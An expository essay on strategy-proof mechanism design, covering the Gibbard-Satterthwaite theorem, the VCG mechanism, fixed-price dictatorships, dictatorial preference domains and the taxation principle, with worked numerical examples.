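# When payments do not prevent dictatorship: strategy-proof mechanisms on restricted preference domains

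## The problem: choosing one alternative for a group when people can be charged

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies rules for making collective decisions when each person's preferences are private. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* treats elections, auctions and a government's decision whether to build a bridge as versions of one task, choosing a single outcome for people who want different things. Whoever runs the procedure has to ask people what they want, and those who understand how the answers affect the outcome may do better by answering falsely.

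Voting can easily give people a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose a voter prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, but knows that *a* cannot win because the other voters hate it. Voting for *a* would not help her, so she votes for *b* to keep *c* from winning. Nisan objects that such voting is opaque and depends on what everyone else does, when the others may be voting strategically too.

One sure way to stop people from lying about their preferences is to let a single person decide. She has no reason to lie because she gets what she asks for, and the others have no reason to lie because their answers don't matter. Whether a group can do better by charging its members money depends on which preferences they might have, and in particular on how they trade money off against the alternatives. For some classes of preferences, good rules exist and can be written down. For others, which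 may be only slightly larger, the only rule left is to let one person choose from a fixed list of prices.

### Types, mechanisms and the conditions on them

A group of n agents must pick one alternative for everyone from a finite set. An agent's type is her private preferences, written as u_a(z), her utility if the group picks a and she pays z. A negative z means that she receives money. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (Ma, Meir and Parkes, 2018) assumes only two things about types. An agent's utility from each alternative falls continuously as her payment rises, and for every alternative some payment is so large that she would rather have her worst alternative for free.

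The domain is the set of types that an agent may have. The best-known domain is the set of quasi-linear types, for which u_a(z) = v_a − z. Here v_a is the value of alternative a in money, and each unit paid lowers utility by one unit.

A mechanism collects a reported type from every agent and returns one alternative and a payment for each agent. It is strategy-proof if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Suppose that, for fixed reports from the others, an agent gets alternative a and payment z if she tells the truth, and alternative a′ and payment z′ if she lies. Strategy-proofness requires u_a(z) ≥ u_a′(z′) for every type she might have, every lie she might tell and every set of reports from the others. She therefore does not need to predict the others' reports when choosing her own.

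Ma and colleagues add four more conditions. One is that the mechanism is deterministic, meaning it doesn't use chance. This excludes some strategy-proof rules, such as putting everyone's ranked ballot in a hat, drawing one and adopting its first choice. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that every strategy-proof rule that combines ranked ballots with chance is a random mixture of rules that each either depend on only one voter's ballot or always choose from the same two alternatives. He judged all such mixtures "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide.

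A mechanism is onto if every alternative wins for some profile of reports. This is a weak condition because it does not require an alternative to win when people like it.

Individual rationality means that no truthful agent ends up worse off than she would be with her worst alternative and no payment. This condition is weak, but it prevents a mechanism from choosing an agent's worst alternative and charging her for it. No subsidy means that the mechanism never pays an agent.

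### What goes wrong without payments

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers the case without payments. If there are at least three alternatives and agents may rank them in any order, then every deterministic, onto and strategy-proof mechanism is a dictatorship, meaning that the same agent always gets her first choice, whatever people report. Gibbard, in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and Satterthwaite, in the working paper *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions* (1974, journal version 1975), proved it independently and by different methods. The theorem holds whether or not ballots allow ties, and even with only two voters.

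The theorem requires at least three alternatives. With only two, majority voting is strategy-proof, since a false vote can only help the alternative the voter likes less. The theorem needs the onto condition for the same reason. A rule that ignores c and takes a majority vote between a and b is strategy-proof and not a dictatorship, though it nominally has three alternatives.

### How payments offer a way out

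A ranking shows that an agent prefers c to b but not by how much, and money gives a way to measure the difference. Let two agents choose among a, b and c, and let both be quasi-linear, with these values:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Agent 2 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Sum | 9 | 11 | 10 |

Alternative b is nobody's favourite, but it has the highest sum. Choosing the alternative with the highest sum of reported values does not by itself make agents honest. If nobody pays, agent 1 can get c by reporting that it is worth 20 to her. If each agent pays the value she reported for the winner, she has a reason to understate that value instead. When agent 1 reports honestly, she pays 6 for b, which is worth 6 to her. If she reports (0, 5, 9), b still wins, with a sum of 10 against 9 for each of the others, and she pays only 5.

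The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism chooses the alternative with the highest total value and charges each agent the loss that her presence imposes on the others. Without agent 1, the mechanism would choose a, which is worth 9 to agent 2. With agent 1 present, it chooses b, which is worth 5 to agent 2, so agent 1 pays the difference of 4. Without agent 2, it would choose c, which is worth 10 to agent 1, while b is worth 6 to her, so agent 2 also pays 4. The payments are equal only by coincidence. After paying, agent 1 has a utility of 2 and agent 2 has a utility of 1.

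Suppose agent 1 reports that c is worth 12 in order to get it. The sums become 9, 11 and 12, and c wins. Agent 2 now gets nothing but could have had 9, so agent 1 pays 9 for an alternative worth only 10 to her, and ends up with 1 instead of 2. Lowering her report does not help either. If she reports (0, 3, 8), a wins, she pays nothing, and she ends up with 0.

No cleverer lie exists, and the reason is short. Agent 1's utility after payment is her own value for the winner, plus agent 2's reported value for the winner, minus 9. The 9 is the most that agent 2 could have had alone, and it comes from agent 2's report, which agent 1 cannot touch. What remains is the group's sum, so agent 1's utility is 0 if a wins, 2 if b wins and 1 if c wins. The mechanism picks the alternative with the highest reported sum, and if agent 1 reports truthfully that is also the best alternative for her. Nisan gives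 the same argument for any number of agents. Agent i pays

max over b of Σ_{j≠i} v_{j,b} − Σ_{j≠i} v_{j,a},

where a is the winner, v_{j,a} is agent j's value for it and the sums run over everyone except i. The amounts that an agent would pay for the various alternatives, her price list, therefore depend only on what the others report.

The mechanism meets the other conditions too. Any alternative can be chosen if somebody values it enough. The payment is the maximum of a set of numbers minus one of those numbers, so it is never negative. An agent can always accept the others' preferred alternative and pay nothing, which is at least as good for her as getting her worst alternative for free.

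Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, give an example in which majority preferences form a cycle. Three voters value alternatives a, b and c at (50, 20, 0), (0, 60, 20) and (40, 0, 50). Majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. The values sum to 90 for a, 80 for b and 70 for c, so a wins. The first and third voters pay 30 each. The second pays nothing because a would have won without her.

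Clarke (1971) devised the charge, in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, for deciding how much of a public good to supply. Groves independently found a similar scheme, and Vickrey had used the same idea for private goods in 1961. Clarke's papers made little impression at first, which Tideman and Tullock blamed on the counterintuitive idea and, in part, on Clarke's difficult writing.

In the running example the mechanism collects 8. If it split this money equally between the two agents, agent 1 could gain by reporting that c is worth 10.8 instead of 10. Alternative b would still win and her own payment would still be 4, but agent 2's payment would rise to 4.8, and agent 1 would receive half of the extra 0.8. Tideman and Tullock concluded that the money must be wasted or given to outsiders, though they thought an equal split would be nearly harmless once about a hundred people vote.

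The payments also do not always cover costs. A bridge that costs 100 and is worth 60 to one citizen and 50 to another is worth building, but the VCG charges are 50 and 40, which leaves the builder 10 short. The charges are designed to keep reports honest, so paying for the bridge is a separate problem.

The no-subsidy condition excludes a simpler variant of VCG that drops the 9 from agent 1's payment and the 10 from agent 2's. Truthful reporting is still optimal, because those terms never depended on the agent's own report. But the mechanism now pays agent 1 the 5 that b is worth to agent 2, and pays agent 2 the 6 that b is worth to agent 1, so it pays out 11 in total, which is b's total value to the two agents.

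### The dictator with a price list

Payments also allow a new kind of dictatorship. In a fixed-price dictatorship, one agent chooses the alternative she likes best at prices that never change. Suppose agent 1 is the dictator, and a, b and c cost her 0, 2 and 7. She values them at 0, 6 and 10, so her utilities are 0 − 0 = 0, 6 − 2 = 4 and 10 − 7 = 3. She chooses b and pays 2, although she would choose c if everything were free.

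The outcome matches VCG's here only by chance. If agent 2's value for a rises from 9 to 14, the sums become 14, 11 and 10, so the VCG mechanism switches to a and charges agent 2 the 10 that agent 1 could have had from c. The dictator still takes b at a price of 2, because no report by agent 2 can change her choice or her payment.

A full dictatorship is a fixed-price dictatorship in which all the prices are zero, so agent 1 takes c. The difference matters to the dictator, who may have to pay when prices are not all zero, but agent 2's preferences have no effect on the outcome in either case.

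A fixed-price dictatorship is strategy-proof on every domain, because the dictator only has to compare a few pairs of alternative and price, whatever her attitude to money. With prices such as (0, 2, 7), it also satisfies no subsidy, since no price is negative, and individual rationality, since a is free. A strategy-proof mechanism therefore always exists, but it remains to ask of each domain whether it has one whose outcome depends on more than one person's preferences.

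### Working out which case one is in

For quasi-linear types the answer is yes, as the running example shows. But the argument for honesty assumed that each unit of money agent 1 pays lowers her utility by one unit, whichever alternative wins and however much she has already paid. Tideman and Tullock saw that this can fail. Their first voter might pay 22 to have b instead of c, and 32 to have a instead of b, but only 50 rather than the full 54 to have a instead of c, because after paying 22 she is poorer and will pay only 28 more.

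Ma and colleagues list tight budgets, shortage of cash and risk aversion as further causes. The earlier *Social Choice for Agents with General Utilities*, by Ma, Meir and Parkes, adds fines that depend on later behaviour, such as those that deter amateur football teams from missing matches. The size of the fine changes the chance that a team turns up, so the cost of the fine does not rise linearly with its size.

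To find out what a particular domain permits, it is easiest to make the checks in this order.

1. Which preferences are possible? Write down the types that each agent might have, over alternatives and payments together. If payments are not available, or there are only two alternatives, much simpler results may settle the matter at once.
2. Are the types parallel? A type is parallel if the extra amount the agent would pay for one alternative over another, at equal utility, does not depend on how well off she is, within the relevant range. Quasi-linear types are parallel, but so are some types with wealth effects, and for all of them a version of VCG still works.
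3. Is the domain rich? Impossibility results need enough types to generate the contradictions. Roberts' theorem, which pins down the possible rules for quasi-linear agents, needs agents whose values can be any numbers. The dictatorship theorem of Ma, Meir and Parkes needs a similarly wide range of parallel types, plus at least one non-parallel type for all but at most one of the agents.
4. Which conditions can the group give up? A committee with an outside budget may not mind paying its members, and one that can live without c may not need its rule to be onto. Either concession can let in mechanisms that the full set of conditions excludes.

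## First check: does the theorem without payments already settle the case?

If a group cannot use money, all that matters about an agent is how she ranks the alternatives, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem may settle the case. The theorem assumes an unrestricted domain, meaning that every agent may have any ranking. There are six possible rankings of three alternatives and 3,628,800 of ten. Most groups can rule out some of these. A council choosing between a small, a medium and a large budget can be fairly sure that nobody likes the medium one least. It then needs to know whether the theorem still holds without the rankings it has ruled out.

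### Removing types and adding them

Strategy-proofness is a list of inequalities. Deleting a type from the domain removes the inequalities in which it appears, whether as the truth or as a lie, and adds no new ones. A strategy-proof mechanism therefore remains strategy-proof after the deletion, and a mechanism that failed only because of the deleted type may become strategy-proof. This makes a dictatorship theorem stronger on a small domain than on a large one, because it shows that only dictatorship works even when there are fewer possible lies to guard against.

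The theorem does not automatically extend to larger domains, even though adding types can only add constraints, because it covers only onto mechanisms. A mechanism that is strategy-proof and onto on the larger domain remains strategy-proof when reports are restricted to the smaller one, but it may no longer be onto. For example, it may choose alternative a only when somebody reports one of the additional types. The theorem then does not apply to the restricted mechanism.

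This can happen with only two agents and three alternatives. Suppose that neither agent can rank a first. The possible rankings, written from best to worst, are bac, bca, cab and cba. Under any onto, strategy-proof mechanism, b must win whenever both agents rank b first. (Start from any reports at which b wins, and switch the agents one at a time to rankings with b on top. If b stopped winning after a switch, the agent who switched would gain by going back to her old report.) The same goes for c. So a can win only if the agents have different first choices, say b for agent 1 and c for agent 2. Agent 1 could make c win by pretending to rank c first, so she must prefer a to c, and her ranking is bac. Agent 2's must be cab for the same reason.

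If agent 1's ranking changes to bca, a can no longer win. b cannot win either, because an agent 1 with the ranking bac would then report bca to get b. So c wins. Likewise, b wins if agent 1 reports bac and agent 2 reports cba. If the reports are bca and cba, agent 1 could get her favourite, b, by reporting bac, and agent 2 could get her favourite, c, by reporting cab. Both b and c would then have to win, which is impossible. Hence a can never win, and no strategy-proof mechanism is onto. Every strategy-proof and onto mechanism on this domain is therefore a dictatorship, but only because there are none.

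Now let the agents also have the ranking abc. Agent 1 gets her first choice unless she reports abc, in which case agent 2 chooses between a and b. If agent 2 chooses b, agent 1 gets her second choice, but she cannot get a by lying, because a can win only when she reports abc. Every alternative can win, and neither agent is a dictator. The smaller domain did not permit a mechanism of this kind.

Kruger and Sanver (2018) use this construction in *Which dictatorial domains are superdictatorial?* to show that a dictatorship result passes to every larger domain exactly when, for each agent, every alternative is the sole first choice of some type she may have. In *A characterization of superdictatorial domains for strategy-proof social choice functions*, Sanver (2007) had already found the same condition for strict rankings.

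A short proof shows that the condition suffices. Give one agent, k, some additional types, and take a strategy-proof and onto mechanism on the enlarged domain. If everybody ranks x first, x wins. The smaller domain already contains such reports for every x, so the mechanism is onto and has a dictator there. (This step takes more work with payments.) Suppose first that the dictator is k. Whatever her new type, she could get her favourite by reporting an old type that ranks it first, so reporting truthfully must also get it for her. Now suppose that the dictator is someone else, and that z wins when k reports a new type. If k instead has an old type that ranks z first, the dictator's favourite wins. If that were not z, k would do better to report the new type, so z must be the dictator's favourite.

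### How few rankings are enough

Aswal, Chatterji and Sen (1999; journal version 2003), in *Dictatorial Domains*, gave a test that uses only agents' first and second choices. Two alternatives a and b are connected if the domain contains a ranking with a first and b second, and another with b first and a second. A domain is linked if its alternatives can be listed so that the second is connected to the first, and each later one is connected to at least two of those before it. If there are at least three alternatives and all agents have the same linked domain of strict rankings, every strategy-proof and onto mechanism is a dictatorship.

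The unrestricted domain is linked because every pair is connected, so the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem follows as a special case. But a much smaller domain is also linked if two alternatives are connected to each other and each of the rest is connected to both. With m alternatives this makes 2m − 3 connections. Each takes two rankings, so 4m − 6 rankings are enough. For ten alternatives that is 34 rankings out of more than three and a half million, and they can order the alternatives from third place down in any way.

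An example with two agents and three mutually connected alternatives shows why connections matter. For any fixed report by agent 1, there is a set of alternatives that agent 2 can bring about, and strategy-proofness means that she always gets her favourite from this set. If agent 1 ranks a first, the set contains a, because a wins when agent 2 also ranks it first.

The set cannot depend on how agent 1 ranks the other two. Suppose agent 2 could get b under one of agent 1's reports with a on top but not under another. If agent 2 ranked b first and a second, the first report would lead to b and the second to a, so agent 1 would always use the second. The set also cannot be just a and c. If it were, and agent 1's ranking were abc and agent 2's were bca, c would win, although agent 1 could have made b win by claiming to rank it first. The set is therefore either a alone or all three alternatives.

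Whichever it is, the same must hold for agent 1's other possible first choices. Suppose that agent 2 could get only a when agent 1 ranked a first, but could get anything when agent 1 ranked b first. If agent 1's true ranking were bac and agent 2 ranked c first, agent 1 would get c by telling the truth and a by lying. So either agent 1 always gets her first choice or agent 2 does. Aswal and colleagues then add further alternatives one at a time, using each one's two connections to earlier alternatives, and extend the result to more agents by induction.

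The test is worth applying to the alternatives that are actually available, because a restriction on preferences can disappear when the list of alternatives gets shorter. Aswal and colleagues consider a club that may admit any subset of its candidates, where whether a member wants a candidate does not depend on who else gets in. The club can then hold a separate majority vote on each candidate, which is strategy-proof. Now suppose there are two candidates, 1 and 2, and the club must admit at least one. The possible outcomes are 1 alone, 2 alone, and both. A member who wants neither may rank them 1, 2, both or 2, 1, both. One who wants only candidate 1 ranks them 1, both, 2, and one who wants only candidate 2 ranks them 2, both, 1. A member who wants both may rank them both, 1, 2 or both, 2, 1. These are all six possible rankings, so only a dictatorship is left. Aswal and colleagues show that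 the same happens with any number of candidates, whichever single subset the club rules out.

### Three alternatives in a line

In the council example, let a, b and c be the small, medium and large budgets. A ranking is single-peaked if an agent likes an alternative less the further it lies from her favourite in either direction. The single-peaked rankings are abc, bac, bca and cba. Duncan Black studied this condition in the 1940s. According to *Arrow on domain conditions* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2019), Kenneth Arrow stressed that the condition requires only that people see the positions of the alternatives in a similar way, and that they may still disagree about which is best.

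Single-peaked rankings connect a with b and b with c, but not a with c, since anyone who ranks a first ranks b second. A linked domain of three alternatives needs all three connections, so the single-peaked domain is not linked.

When preferences are single-peaked, the median rule is strategy-proof without payments. Each agent names her favourite alternative, and the median of these wins. An agent whose favourite is not the median can change the outcome only by naming an alternative on the other side of the median, which moves the outcome further from her favourite. With three agents, any alternative named by two of them wins, so the rule is onto and no agent is a dictator. With an even number of agents, the group can add one fixed vote so that there is a single median.

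A domain that is not linked does not always have a non-dictatorial strategy-proof mechanism, so a second test is useful. It looks for two alternatives, a and b, such that everybody who ranks a first must rank b second. If they exist, a mechanism can give agent 1 her first choice unless it is a, in which case agent 2 chooses between a and b. Aswal and colleagues prove that this mechanism is always strategy-proof. With three alternatives, removing any one ranking creates such a pair. If acb is impossible, for instance, then whoever ranks a first ranks b second. So if there are three alternatives and each can be somebody's favourite, only the full set of six rankings forces dictatorship.

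With four alternatives, there are domains that neither test settles. Suppose the alternatives lie on a circle and each agent ranks them by starting at her favourite and going round in either direction, which gives eight rankings. Each alternative is connected only to its two neighbours, so no three alternatives are all connected to each other and the domain is not linked. No first choice determines the second either. The domain still forces dictatorship. Aswal and colleagues found the exact condition for four alternatives, which also involves the third and fourth places in the rankings.

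### Small lies and whole-number budgets

*Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship* (Panda, Pramanik and Saxena, 2026) considers agents who can lie only by swapping two neighbouring alternatives in their true ranking. A mechanism is locally strategy-proof if no agent gains from such a lie. This requirement is weaker than ordinary strategy-proofness, so more mechanisms can meet it, and it is harder to prove that only dictatorships do. On the circle with eight rankings, no two rankings are one swap apart, so every mechanism is locally strategy-proof, including majority rules, even though ordinary strategy-proofness allows only dictatorship.

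Their condition has two parts. First, single swaps must connect any two rankings in the domain without leaving it. Second, from any ranking, such swaps must be able to reach at least two different new first choices, keeping the original first choice on top until the last swap. Single-peaked rankings fail the second part. With three alternatives, the only ranking that starts with a is abc, and the only swap that stays in the domain leads to bac.

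Panda and colleagues prove that every domain that meets both parts of the condition forces dictatorship under ordinary strategy-proofness. This includes some domains that are not linked. Suppose four alternatives lie on a line, and agents may have either single-peaked rankings or the opposite kind, in which alternatives on each side of the least favourite rank higher the farther they are from it. Neighbours on the line are connected, and so are the two ends, but no three alternatives are all connected to one another. This domain is not linked, but it meets the new condition. Under local strategy-proofness, the condition is necessary for a domain to force dictatorship, and it is also sufficient if the mechanisms on the domain can depend only on first choices. It is not known whether they always do, or exactly which domains force dictatorship under ordinary strategy-proofness.

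*Discrete Budget Aggregation* (Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke, 2025) applies the linked condition to dividing budgets. A group must split a whole number of units, such as hours or job openings, among several projects, and each project must get a whole number. Each voter names her ideal split and dislikes an actual split in proportion to its total distance from her ideal. If voters must also name whole numbers, some strategy-proof mechanisms are not dictatorships. These mechanisms add artificial votes for each project and raise them step by step until the projects' median votes add up to the budget. If voters may name fractions, every strategy-proof and onto mechanism for three or more projects is a dictatorship.

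A budget of one unit and three projects is enough to show the difference. A voter whose ideal is to give the whole unit to project 1 is equally unhappy with projects 2 and 3, so she has no reason to vote for either. If every voter has an ideal of this kind, the group can choose the project with the most votes. A voter whose ideal split is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is at a distance of 1 from giving everything to project 1, 1.4 from project 2 and 1.6 from project 3. She therefore ranks the projects strictly, and other fractional ideals produce the other five strict rankings. For larger budgets, Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues prove that fractional ideals produce a linked domain. In practice, the group can limit the gain from lying by first rounding everyone's ballot to whole numbers. With m projects, a lie then brings a voter at most m units closer to her ideal, which matters little if the budget is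 large.

### What changes when people can pay

Treating each combination of an alternative and a payment as a separate alternative does not bring payments under the same theorems, because everybody prefers to pay less. No agent ranks "b for 5" above "b for 4", so "b for 5" is nobody's first choice when "b for 4" is available. It is therefore connected to no other outcome, and the domain cannot be linked.

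The preference for paying less may not be what makes good mechanisms possible. *The structure of strategy-proof rules* (Alcalde-Unzu and Vorsatz, 2024) considers domains that are restricted only by fixed comparisons, such as "everybody ranks x above y", and that contain every strict ranking consistent with them. On such a domain, every strategy-proof rule is still a dictatorship unless it has exactly two possible outcomes. This theorem does not cover restrictions of the form "if she prefers this, then she also prefers that". Single-peakedness is one example: if a, b and c lie in that order, an agent who prefers a to b must also prefer b to c. Quasi-linear preferences impose many such restrictions. For instance, an agent who prefers b for 4 to a for nothing must also prefer b for 5 to a for 1. The theorem also assumes that nobody is ever indifferent, but with payments, agent 2 does not care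 whether agent 1 pays 4 or 5.

### Public goods and the dictator's menu

Economists who study public goods have proved dictatorship theorems that do allow for money, building on earlier theorems in which agents care only about the public goods. Everyone gets the same amount of a public good, such as policing, so a bundle of public goods is an alternative that the group chooses for all its members. Barberà and Peleg (1990) allowed every continuous utility function over bundles and proved that a strategy-proof mechanism with at least three possible outcomes is a dictatorship. Zhou (1991) allowed only continuous, quasi-concave utility functions, for which a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two, and proved that dictatorship still follows if the possible outcomes do not all lie on one straight line. With a single public good, the outcomes do all lie on a line and preferences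 are single-peaked, so median rules are strategy-proof without being dictatorial.

Both proofs use agents who can have too much of a public good. Moreno (1999), in *Strategy-proof allocation mechanisms for pure public goods economies when preferences are monotonic*, assumed instead that more is never worse. Call a possible outcome undominated if no other has at least as much of every good and more of some. If there are at least three undominated outcomes, a strategy-proof mechanism has a dictator whenever all agents strictly want more of every good. The result is slightly weaker than Barberà and Peleg's, because agents without such strict preferences can create exceptions. In one of Moreno's examples, agent 1 spends the budget on one of three goods, but agent 2 can cancel everything by reporting that she values only combinations of all three. If she really has these preferences, she gains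 nothing by cancelling, since a single good is worthless to her. Moreno shows that exceptions of this kind always waste resources.

The median rule can work again if utility functions must be increasing as well as concave. Suppose there are two public goods, with amounts x₁ and x₂ that must satisfy x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. Each agent's favourite point is then on the curved edge of the feasible set, and she likes other points on the edge less the further they are from her favourite, so the group can choose the median favourite along the edge. The possible outcomes do not lie on a straight line, so Zhou's theorem does not extend to increasing utility functions.

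Moreno and Moscoso (2011), in *Strategy-proof allocation mechanisms for economies with public goods*, added goods that only some agents care about, such as the money an agent has left after paying. Suppose every agent's domain contains all continuous utility functions over the public goods and her own private goods that never fall as her private goods increase. Then any strategy-proof mechanism that chooses among at least three bundles of public goods is a dictatorship. They also proved a version for quasi-concave utility functions, which again requires that the bundles not all lie on one line.

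Under Moreno and Moscoso's definition, a dictator gets the best combination of bundle and private goods among those that the mechanism ever gives her. The dictator in the earlier example, who could have a, b and c for 0, 2 and 7, fits this definition. She would prefer c for 5, but the mechanism never gives her that combination. The definition also leaves open what the others pay. If the mechanism must also be efficient, so that no feasible outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody, the dictator chooses from everything that is feasible. Efficiency would rule out charging her 7 for c if the money went to waste, since letting her keep it would make her better off and nobody worse off.

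The VCG mechanism is strategy-proof and not a dictatorship, but it does not contradict these theorems because it works for a smaller domain, that of quasi-linear utility functions. These are separable, meaning each is the sum of one term for the alternative and one for money. Moreno and Moscoso's domain also contains utility functions in which money matters more under some alternatives than under others, and their proof depends on these functions.

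The running example shows how VCG fails when such a type is possible. Agent 2 values a, b and c at 9, 5 and 0, so agent 1 faces prices of 0, 4 and 9. Let agent 1's utility be −z for a, 6 − z for b and 30 − 3z for c, where z is her payment. Each unit she pays lowers her utility three times as much under c as under a or b. Her willingness to pay is 0, 6 and 10, the same as her earlier values. If she reports these values, she again gets b for 4 and a utility of 2. If she says that c is worth 12 to her, she again gets c for 9. This lie gave her a utility of 1 before, but it now gives her 30 − 27 = 3, which is more than she gets by telling the truth.

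Moreno and Moscoso's theorem still does not settle the general case with payments, because its proof starts with agents who care only about the bundle of public goods. Barberà and Peleg's theorem (or Zhou's) implies that one of these agents is a dictator, and Moreno and Moscoso then show that she is also the dictator when the agents have other types. Their domain must therefore include people who would not mind paying any amount, whom Ma, Meir and Parkes exclude by assumption. The public-goods theorems do not cover domains that go beyond quasi-linear preferences but in which everybody minds paying.

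## Checking strategy-proofness through the prices each agent faces

To find out which mechanisms are possible when everybody minds paying, it helps to have a quick way of recognising a strategy-proof mechanism. The definition compares every possible type with every possible lie, but an equivalent test replaces the lies with prices. A deterministic mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when it meets two conditions:

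1. **Price condition.** The others' reports alone determine what an agent pays for each alternative. Her own report can change which alternative wins, but not what she pays if a given alternative wins.
2. **Agreement condition.** The winning alternative is a favourite of every agent at her own prices.

The payments in the price condition make up the agent's price list. Given the others' reports, some alternatives may lose no matter what she reports. These alternatives have an infinite price, so she never wants them.

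### Why the test works

Suppose first that the mechanism is strategy-proof and the other agents' reports are fixed. An agent must then pay the same amount after any two reports that make alternative a win, which is the price condition. If she paid 5 after one and 3 after the other, she would gain by submitting the second when the first was her true type. The winner must also be one of her favourites at the listed prices. If a won when she told the truth but she preferred b at its price, that price would be finite, so some report of hers would make b win, and she would gain by submitting it.

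For the other direction, suppose the mechanism meets both conditions. Whatever an agent reports, she gets some alternative at its listed price, and her report cannot change the list. Reporting truthfully already gives her the best combination of alternative and price on the list, so she cannot gain by lying.

Nisan gives this proof for quasi-linear types. Ma and colleagues point out that it also covers general types, because it uses only the fact that people prefer to pay less.

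Economists call this result the taxation principle. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) traces it back at least to a 1979 paper by Hammond, and the name to Guesnerie in 1981. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, describes a parallel line of work in the Soviet Union, where Burkov and Enaleev proved the same equivalence in 1985. They studied a central body that assigns plans to its subordinates based on their reports. Burkov proposed giving each subordinate the plan its own report ranks best, from a set that this report cannot influence.

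### The VCG mechanism as price lists

In the running example, the VCG mechanism gives the two agents these lists:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's prices | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Agent 1's values minus prices | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 2's prices | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent 2's values minus prices | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Each agent's prices come from the other agent's values, so the price condition holds. Both agents want b most, and b wins.

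The agents agree even though their prices are very different. Agent 1's utilities are the alternatives' total values minus 9, as before, and agent 2's are the same totals minus 10. Subtracting the same number from every total does not change their ranking, so each agent's favourite is the alternative with the highest total. The same argument holds for any number of quasi-linear agents and any reports, so the VCG mechanism always meets the agreement condition.

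The argument still works if the group gives some agents more weight than others, or favours some alternatives. Let k_i be agent i's weight and C_a a constant for alternative a, and let the group choose the alternative with the highest Σ k_i v_{i,a} + C_a. An agent with a positive weight then faces the price

[max over b of (Σ_{j≠i} k_j v_{j,b} + C_b) − (Σ_{j≠i} k_j v_{j,a} + C_a)] / k_i

for alternative a. This is the weighted VCG mechanism. If agent 2's values count double and there are no constants, the weighted totals are 18, 16 and 10, so a wins. Agent 1 faces (0, 8, 18) and agent 2 faces (5, 2, 0). Their utilities are (0, −2, −8) and (4, 3, 0), so both want a. The division by k_i is there because a unit of agent 2's value adds two units to the weighted total, so she should pay only half of what she costs agent 1 in those units.

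### Standard price lists

Both lists in the table contain a zero and no negative price. We call such a list standard. Under a fairly mild assumption about the domain, a mechanism's lists are all standard exactly when it satisfies individual rationality and no subsidy.

The assumption concerns an agent's willingness to pay for each alternative, which is the payment at which she is indifferent between that alternative and getting her worst alternative for free. It is zero for her worst alternative. For both agents in the running example, willingness to pay equals value. A domain has unrestricted willingness to pay if every list of non-negative amounts that contains a zero is the willingness to pay of some type in the domain. Ma and colleagues prove that, on such a domain, a deterministic and strategy-proof mechanism satisfies individual rationality and no subsidy exactly when every price list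 it can produce is standard.

The no-subsidy condition holds exactly when no price is negative. Every finite price on a list is what the agent pays after some report, so a negative price would mean that the mechanism sometimes pays her.

Individual rationality rules out price lists on which every price is positive. Suppose an agent faces the prices 2, 3 and 8. The domain includes a type with zero willingness to pay for every alternative. An agent of this type pays at least 2 whichever alternative wins, so she is worse off than if she got her worst alternative for free. At least one price must therefore be zero or lower, and since the no-subsidy condition rules out negative prices, it must be zero. Conversely, if one alternative is free, individual rationality holds. By the agreement condition, the outcome is at least as good for her as getting that alternative for free, which is at least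 as good as getting her worst alternative for free.

Only the step from individual rationality to a zero price needs unrestricted willingness to pay. If everybody were known to be willing to pay at least 5 for a, a dictator facing the prices (1, 3, 8) could always get a for 1, so she would never be worse off than with her worst alternative for free, even though none of these prices is zero.

Which alternative is free can depend on the others' reports. In the running example, alternative a is free for agent 1 and alternative c for agent 2, each being the other agent's favourite. The analysis is simpler when all agents agree that one outcome is worst, such as getting nothing in an auction. Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2020), in *Mechanism design without quasilinearity*, show that if an agent can obtain this outcome, a strategy-proof mechanism is individually rational for her exactly when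 it never charges her for that outcome.

### How far the choice rule determines the prices

If the group always chooses the alternative with the highest total value, that rule determines the differences between an agent's prices. Let agent 1 value a and c at 0 and b at x, while agent 2's values for a, b and c stay at 9, 5 and 0. Then b wins if x is above 4, and a wins if it is below. If b cost agent 1 5 more than a, she would get b at x = 4.5 but prefer a. If b cost only 3 more, she would get a at x = 3.5 but prefer b. So b must cost exactly 4 more than a, and the same argument shows that c must cost 9 more than a.

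The lists (−9, −5, 0), (0, 4, 9) and (1, 5, 10) all have these differences, but only (0, 4, 9) is standard. The VCG payments are therefore the only ones that make this choice rule strategy-proof and satisfy individual rationality and no subsidy.

Nisan proves a general version for quasi-linear types. If the possible values form a connected set, two payment rules that make the same choice rule strategy-proof can differ, for each agent, only by an amount that depends solely on the others' reports. Without connectedness, the payments can differ in other ways. For example, if agent 1's values had to be whole numbers and ties went to a, her price for b could be anywhere from 4 to 5 higher than her price for a.

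Adding 1 to every price never changes a quasi-linear agent's favourite, but it can change the favourite of other types. The agent from the previous section, whose utilities are −z for a, 6 − z for b and 30 − 3z for c, wants c at the prices (0, 4, 9). At (1, 5, 10) her utilities are −1, 1 and 0, so she wants b. This is why the freedom to shift an agent's prices can disappear on larger domains. Kazumura and colleagues consider domains that contain every type within some distance, however small, of a quasi-linear type, provided that the agent will pay more for better alternatives as she gets richer. On such a domain, at most one payment rule makes a given choice rule strategy-proof, even without requiring individual rationality or no subsidy.

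### Dictatorship as price lists

In a fixed-price dictatorship, the dictator's price list is constant. In the earlier example it is (0, 2, 7), and agent 1 takes b. Agent 2 cannot affect the outcome, so her list is (∞, 0, ∞), which makes b free and the other alternatives unavailable. If agent 1's preferences changed and she took c instead, agent 2's list would become (∞, ∞, 0). The price condition allows this because agent 2's list depends on agent 1's report and not on agent 2's own. The agreement condition also holds, because the dictator gets her favourite alternative at her prices, and it is the only one with a finite price for agent 2.

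Ma and colleagues write a constant rule in the same way. If alternative a always wins and nobody pays, each agent faces a price of zero for a and an infinite price for every other alternative.

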